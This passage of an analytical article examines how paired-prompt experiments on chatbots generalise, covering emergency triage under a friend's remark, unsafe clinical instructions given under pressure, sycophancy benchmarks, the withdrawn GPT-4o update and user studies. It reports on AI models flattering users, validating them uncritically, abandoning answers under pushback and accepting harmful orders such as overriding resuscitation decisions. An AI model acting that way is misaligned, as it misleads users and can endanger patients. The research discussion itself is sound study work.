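Their only test of the remark was the small rerun of the asthma and ketoacidosis prompts described earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.6 gave inconsistent answers. On the ketoacidosis case, Claude recommended emergency care in all eight versions without a remark, but in only one of eight with a remark. On the asthma case, it recommended emergency care in five of eight versions without a remark and two of eight with one. A remark can evidently have a large effect on at least one model's advice in a clear emergency. These prompts used the original letter format, so they don't show whether the effect would be the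 same in free text.

### A best case or a misleading test?

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their error rate is probably a lower bound, because their case descriptions are complete and well organised, and the model is unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages that real patients send. They were more cautious in a reply to a reviewer in the *Peer Review File*, saying that the direction and size of any difference need direct testing. They also acknowledged that they had used one standard prompt template and tried no alternative wordings.

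The part of their argument about missing information is plausible. In the clear cases, ChatGPT Health was correct 77.9 percent of the time when the prompt included findings such as laboratory results, and 54.6 percent when it didn't. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* (2026) also found the most safety-critical errors when it framed questions as coming from a patient instead of a doctor, although it tested only one model.

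But the prompt prevented the model from asking for missing information, which a real chatbot can do. The reported under-triage rate of 51.6 percent covers only asthma and ketoacidosis, so it can't be a lower bound for emergencies in general. Adding the four textbook emergencies that the researchers tested later, each with the same number of responses, would lower the rate to 33 out of 192, or 17 percent. OpenAI may have updated the model between the two tests, and neither figure reflects the mix of emergencies that real users have.

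The best-case argument also doesn't show how strongly a friend's remark would affect the answers real users get. Vague symptoms could make more cases borderline, which would increase the remark's effect. But a long, rambling message could contain many other details that influence the answer, so the remark might matter less.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In a fuller reply reported by Medical Economics, the company said it designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions and add context.

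The second study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues partly supports OpenAI. In patient-style free text, 60 percent of answers made their advice to seek more urgent care conditional on further information, and 37 percent asked the patient a direct question. The researchers identified these answers with keyword searches, so the figures are approximate. They propose a test with pre-written patient replies, so that a model can ask questions before making its recommendation.

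A test can find a real fault even if it is unlike typical use. To show that the result is misleading, OpenAI would need evidence that the product gives better advice in typical conversations. Follow-up questions could correct an error caused by missing information, but they might not reduce the influence of a friend's opinion that is still in the conversation. OpenAI can test this more easily than outside researchers because it has access to the product's settings and past versions.

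### Invented cases and hospital records

Researchers can also make a test more realistic by using real text. In their experiment on unsafe instructions, Omar and colleagues compared cases they had invented with cases based on 100 real discharge recommendations. Across all conditions, the models made harmful choices in 8.1 percent of the invented cases and 30.0 percent of the discharge cases. The researchers suggest that unsafe requests are easier to recognise in invented cases, while real records contain ambiguities that make such requests look legitimate.

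But the tasks also differed. The invented cases included flagrant violations, such as overriding a do-not-resuscitate order or falsifying records. In the discharge example, the researchers added a request to skip a patient's follow-up tests to the real text, which sounds less serious. Models might accept such a request more readily even if the rest of the text were invented. Rewriting the same discharge cases in the style of the invented ones would show how much of the gap comes from using real text.

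### New versions and real users

A company can change a model while its name stays the same. OpenAI told Pulse, in *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, that it continuously updates and refines its model. This is a reason to repeat a test, but it doesn't show that an update has fixed the problem. The reversal of racial bias between generations of models in hiring audits suggests that updates can also introduce new effects. Researchers can keep a fixed set of paired cases and rerun it after each update, along with some new cases, since the old ones may have entered the training data.

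Even if an experiment perfectly predicts a model's answer, it doesn't predict what people will do with that answer. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI system that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. The system's guidance matched local guidelines in 99 percent of cases, but 7.8 percent of encounters included a harmful recommendation. Clinicians at least partly followed the harmful advice in 59 percent of those encounters, or 4.6 percent of all encounters. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

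How much a friend's remark affects patients would also depend on how many follow the chatbot's advice. If the remark caused 10 in 100 patients to receive less urgent advice, and six of those 10 followed it, the remark would have changed six decisions through the chatbot. It might also change decisions directly, because a patient whose friend is reassuring may be reluctant to go to hospital whatever the chatbot recommends. Measuring the chatbot's contribution would require randomising the advice that patients see, which would be unethical if some of it were unsafe.

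### Which findings are most likely to carry over

Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, distinguish three ways an experiment can match real life: the direction of an effect, which attributes matter most, and the size of the effect. For models, it helps to start with the simpler claim that a cue can have an effect at all.

The claim that a social cue can change a model's answers in real use needs the least evidence. If a remark reliably changes a model's answer in a controlled test, it can also change the answer when a real user sends a similar message to the same model with the same settings. But a test that finds no effect doesn't show that the cue has no effect in real use, because the test may have used cases that were too clear or a format that gave the cue little chance to change the answer.

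The direction of a cue's effect is less certain to carry over to real use, as the results for women running for Congress show. It is most likely to carry over when the cue shifts decisions in the same direction in every kind of case researchers try, because a different mix of those cases can't reverse the average. For the friend's remark in ChatGPT Health, the direction is unclear even within the original experiment, because the shifts split almost evenly between more and less urgent care.

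The ranking of cues can stay the same even when the overall error rate changes a lot. Omar and colleagues report the same ranking in the written and discharge cases. An order from a superior had the largest effect, followed by an assurance that someone else was responsible. Peer pressure and threats had smaller effects. But the differences between the cues were small, and both sets of cases used the same models, kinds of pressure and multiple-choice format. The matching rankings are therefore weaker evidence than a match between a test and real use would be.

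The size of an effect is the hardest result to carry over to real use. In the hospital experiment, an order from a superior raised the error rate by more than twice as many percentage points in the discharge cases as in the written ones, but it multiplied the odds of an error by about the same amount in both. An odds ratio may therefore transfer better than a difference in percentage points when one setting has many more errors than another. A company would still need its own error rate to convert the ratio into a number of affected decisions.

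An effect's size can also depend on how much other information people have. De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that varied how much voters knew about imaginary candidates. Sharing a voter's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 62 points when the voter had little other information, but by only 38 points when the voter had a lot.

Fu and Li similarly argue that experiments often exaggerate effects because they direct people's attention to a few attributes that might go unnoticed in real life. They think the Swiss surveys matched the real votes so well largely because respondents and voters had almost the same information. They also cite a study in Brazil by Boas, Hidalgo and Melo, in which voters punished corrupt politicians in a survey but did nothing when they received the same kind of information about their own mayor.

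A model may overlook details for different reasons than a busy voter, so researchers can't assume that every cue would have a smaller effect in real use. They can test this by placing the same remark in a short case description, in a full medical record and, separately, in a long conversation.

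## What do these experiments miss about sycophancy in deployed systems?

A friend's remark can change a model's decision without any sycophancy, because the friend is not the user. Sycophancy can also affect the rest of an answer without changing the decision. Suppose the patient with the swollen calf writes, "I'm sure I just pulled a muscle." The model might recommend seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours with or without that sentence. But when the sentence is included, the model might praise the patient's judgment and leave out the possibility of a blood clot. A paired test that recorded only the level of urgency would show no effect.

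That problem comes from what researchers score, not from the paired design. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used a paired test to measure which arguments a chatbot raises. They wrote opening messages for 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and changed only which way the user was leaning. Another model then checked the responses against a list of arguments for each side. They estimate that the chatbot raised about 31 percent of the arguments on the user's side and 20 percent on the other side. The gap they report is 23 points, rather than about 11, because it adds the shifts for the two sets of arguments.

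### Protecting the user's self-image

Early measures of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model agreed with a user's stated belief, which researchers could mark as right or wrong. But people who ask for advice often state no such belief. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A model can protect face by affirming the user or avoiding anything that would challenge them.

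The researchers measured four kinds of social sycophancy. Three of them are validation (endorsing the user's feelings or perspective), indirectness (hedging instead of giving clear guidance), and framing (accepting the user's assumptions without question). The score for each of these three is the model's rate minus the rate in human replies to the same prompts. The table shows the average for 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice.

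| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

The human replies came from Reddit users and professional columnists, who may be blunter than a friend or counsellor, so a model gentler than these writers isn't necessarily too gentle. Cheng and colleagues say the ideal behaviour remains an open question.

Measuring the fourth kind, moral sycophancy, avoids this problem because it doesn't require a human standard for tone. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts whose writers the community had judged not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. On average, the models told both sides they were not at fault in 48 percent of the pairs. The rate was 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini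 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5 and 68 percent for Llama 3 8B.

This is a paired test in which the cue is the side the user is on. The test is imperfect because each narrator may tell the story differently enough to deserve a different verdict. The researchers also rewrote the stories in the third person, which gives a rough check on whether the model favoured the user or just the main character.

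| Response to both sides of a conflict | GPT-4o, first person | GPT-4o, third person | Llama 3.3 70B, first person | Llama 3.3 70B, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not at fault" | 40% | 35% | 67% | 68% |
| Emotional validation | 69% | 29% | 57% | 4% |

The verdicts hardly changed, so most of this leniency doesn't seem to depend on the main character being the user. The tone changed a great deal, though some of the drop in validation is unavoidable because a third-person story doesn't present the user's own feelings. A study that recorded only verdicts would still have missed the change in tone, which was the part of the response that depended most on the user.

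Models can also rank differently on social sycophancy than on agreement with factual claims. Cheng and colleagues found Gemini the least socially sycophantic and GPT-4o highly so. An earlier benchmark based on factual challenges had ranked the two in the opposite order.

### Asking and telling

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models are more sycophantic when a user states an idea instead of asking about it (*Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions with no clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in certainty ("I believe", "I am convinced" or a plain claim), in perspective ("I" or "the user") and in whether they affirmed or denied the idea. Two models graded the responses of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from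 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

Questions scored close to zero, and statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Adding "I believe" or "the user believes" to a plain claim raised the score much more than strengthening a belief into a conviction did. First-person wording also scored higher than third-person wording.

Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the scoring. A neutral question expresses no view, so the model has nothing to agree with and can hardly score highly for excessive agreement. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing how often the model supports an idea when the user affirms it, denies it or asks about it. The comparison between beliefs and plain claims is fairer because both give the model something to agree with.

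The researchers also tested ways to reduce sycophancy. The table shows how much each one lowered the odds of a higher score, calculated from their estimates.

| Change | Odds of a higher sycophancy score divided by |
|---|---|
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 1.9 |
| Tell the model to turn the statement into a question first | 2.6 |
| Have another model turn it into a question and pass on only that | 5.4 |

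The choice of grader mattered about as much as some of these remedies. The odds of a higher score were about 4.2 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as with GPT-5. The analysis adjusts for this difference, so it shouldn't bias the comparisons, but the absolute scores are hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute also cautions in its summary of *Ask Don't Tell* that the prompts were artificial and each conversation had only one turn.

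*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) also points out that a scale that starts at zero can show an improvement but can't show that a model has started to contradict users because they want agreement. A net effect can be negative, so it would reveal this overcorrection.

### Cues that users choose

In *Ask Don't Tell*, the researchers decided which claims came with "I am convinced". Real users decide for themselves, and the people and subjects behind their confident messages differ from the rest. Suppose a model agrees with users at these rates:

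| Subject | No conviction expressed | Conviction expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 40% | 50% |
| Medicine | 10% | 12% |

An experiment with equal numbers of messages on each subject would find that conviction raises agreement by 6 percentage points. Now suppose that in real use, 90 percent of the messages with conviction are about hobbies, compared with 10 percent of the others. The average effect on the messages in which users express conviction is then

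0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 points

Simply comparing the two groups of messages in the company's records would give a third answer, a difference of 33.2 points, with 46.2 percent agreement when users express conviction and 13 percent when they don't. Most of that difference arises because the model agrees more about hobbies, whatever the wording.

If subject were the only difference, researchers could get from 6 points to 9.2 by reweighting the experiment, as with any other change in the mix of cases. But people may also sound convinced because they have good evidence, in which case the model is right to agree. In a longer conversation, the model's behaviour can also affect the cue. For example, users may insist more strongly after the model contradicts them than after it praises them.

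Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted to discuss a particular decision with a chatbot, then assigned the conversations at random for about 99 percent of them. This let the researchers estimate the chatbot's effect separately for people who wanted its help and people who didn't. The same approach could work for wording if users wrote their own messages and the experimenter randomly decided whether to remove "I am convinced" before the model saw them.

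### Pushback, memory and personalisation

In a pushback test, the model answers a question, the user objects without giving a reason, and the model answers again. An earlier benchmark, SycEval, found more agreement when the user's view came in the first message than when the user objected afterwards. But *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that the first message also named a specific answer, while the later objection only said that the model was wrong. Seeing an answer, rather than timing, could therefore explain the difference, so the 2026 study adds a version in which the later objection names the answer too.

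Models give in to objections, as they do to peers, more often when they are unsure. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore uses the term "pure sycophancy" only when a model with no measured uncertainty abandons its answer. The distinction is useful, but the cut-off is strict, because a model that is 99 percent sure has little more reason to give in to an unexplained objection than one that is completely sure.

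*TRUTH DECAY* (2025) continues the objections for several rounds and measures accuracy and changes of answer after each one. This can show whether pressure builds up, but the total number of changed answers will rise even if it doesn't. If a model had an independent 10 percent chance of giving in to each objection, the chance that it had done so at least once after five rounds would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

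Researchers would need to show that the chance per round increases, and that it increases more than in a conversation with the same number of neutral follow-ups.

Deployed chatbots may also remember their users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice with and without each student's history. A short profile summarising the user raised the measure of excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout's score rose with the full conversations instead, by 25%.

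Knowing the user explains only part of this, because an artificial conversation unrelated to any participant also raised agreement, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini.

Researchers at Meta found a similar pattern in a larger experiment. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), 14 models replied to messages written for imaginary users. The researchers counted inappropriate agreement, which includes failing to mention a problem when the model should have. Putting a matching profile directly before the message raised the rate by 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different imaginary user also raised it, but a long analytical text slightly lowered it, so length alone can't explain the increase.

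Neither experiment shows how sycophancy develops as a person and a model respond to each other. The students' conversations were all with GPT-4.1 Mini, so the other four models were continuing from answers they hadn't generated. In the Meta study, each imaginary user sent one fixed message that didn't depend on anything the model said.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had together probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the company's usual tests and users who tried it had liked it, but none of the tests OpenAI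 used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

A paired test of a friend's remark would probably have missed most of this, because the problem was how the model treated the user. Researchers would have had a better chance of catching it if they had presented the same reckless plan as the user's idea or as somebody else's and compared how often the model endorsed it.

Even that test could have missed general flattery, because an updated model that praised every plan would have praised both versions equally. Running the same prompts before and after the update could have caught this, if researchers had scored the praise as well as the decision. Comparing single responses would still have missed sycophancy that appeared only in long conversations or when the model had a stored memory of the user.

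Comparing versions shows whether a model has become worse, but the earlier version may not have been acceptable either. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update, and it already validated people asking for advice 56 percentage points more often than human replies did.

It is less certain that users' ratings generally teach models to flatter. In the advice data that Cheng and colleagues examined, 38 percent of preferred responses validated the user, compared with 33 percent of rejected ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people tended to prefer the more agreeable response in three datasets, but this preference was often clearest where agreement was justified. It almost disappeared in one dataset, which sampled people from five countries. A small preference could still matter if training amplified it, or if a model learned to agree in general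 from cases where agreement was right.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

Experiments on models can't show whether sycophancy harms anyone. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

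People who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the approving chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The experiment compared approval with disapproval but had no neutral chatbot and no group that decided without AI, a limit that Cheng and colleagues partly acknowledge. We therefore can't tell how much of the 0.49-point gap came from approval making people less willing to apologise and how much came from criticism making them more willing.

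Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without AI. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten of 30 decisions, which included investing, giving to strangers, estimating a tax bill and supporting a policy. Most decisions affected their pay. Participants first said which of two directions they leaned in. They then decided alone or after a short conversation with a chatbot, which either resembled ChatGPT or was told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

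The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with deciding alone. "Up" means the higher choice, such as sending more money.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that favoured the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Choices of people leaning up | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Choices of people leaning down | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between the two groups | −0.22 | −0.03 |

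Without AI, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by about a fifth, even though most of its arguments supported what the user already wanted to do. The more sycophantic chatbot made no clear difference. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82 percent expected the ordinary chatbot to push the groups further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned something from the conversations and allowed for the chatbot's bias. Answers to questions with a correct solution became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. But most of the decisions have no right answer, so a choice further from someone's first inclination isn't necessarily better.

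The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both found that a more sycophantic chatbot leaves people closer to their original view than a less sycophantic one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the gap between the groups was about 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann disagree with the claim that people would be better off without the chatbot. That claim is a common reading of Cheng and colleagues, who didn't test it.

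People preferred an approving chatbot to a disapproving one, but found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. These results are also compatible, since users may like some validation without wanting more than current products provide.

The remaining difference may come from the subject. A person who has quarrelled with a friend wants to feel in the right, and the chatbot gets only one side of the story. Someone estimating a tax bill has less emotionally at stake and can learn facts from the answer. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between their moral and non-moral decisions, but none of those decisions involved a participant's own relationships. An experiment that gave people with real conflicts an ordinary chatbot, a critical one or none would settle much of the question.

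### Conversations, records and field experiments

Researchers can extend paired tests to longer conversations by randomising what the user says at each turn. Shapira and colleagues did this for a single step, by showing a model its own earlier answer and adding a reply that began "Are you sure?" Scripted replies give every model the same treatment, but they may not make sense after an unexpected answer. Another model could play the user and respond to what the tested model says, but it might give in sooner or argue more politely than a person would, so researchers would need to check its behaviour against real conversations. Live participants avoid this problem but cost far more, and they may not care about a conversation that a researcher has asked them to have.

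Records of real use would show how often people ask for reassurance, argue with the model or return to the same worry over several weeks. Public collections aren't much help for studying long exchanges. Users in WildChat, a widely used collection, average only 2.5 turns, according to Jain and colleagues. Companies have much longer records, but these are private. Researchers can rerun a model on a real message with one sentence removed, but this tests only the next response. They can't use the rest of the recorded conversation, because the user might have replied differently to the new response.

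A field experiment would randomly give real users a more or less sycophantic version of a product and follow them over time. It could measure the combined effect of memory, repeated use and users' own choices, which no test on prompts can do. It would need the company's cooperation. Giving people a version that might harm them would be unethical, but comparing the current model with a less sycophantic one would be easier to justify.

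Choosing which outcome to measure would still be difficult. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update was a small field experiment, and the users' approval was misleading. A company can easily record ratings and return visits, but not whether someone apologised to a friend or saw a doctor, because those things happen outside the product. Researchers would have to ask users later, and those who had stopped using the chatbot might be the least likely to answer.
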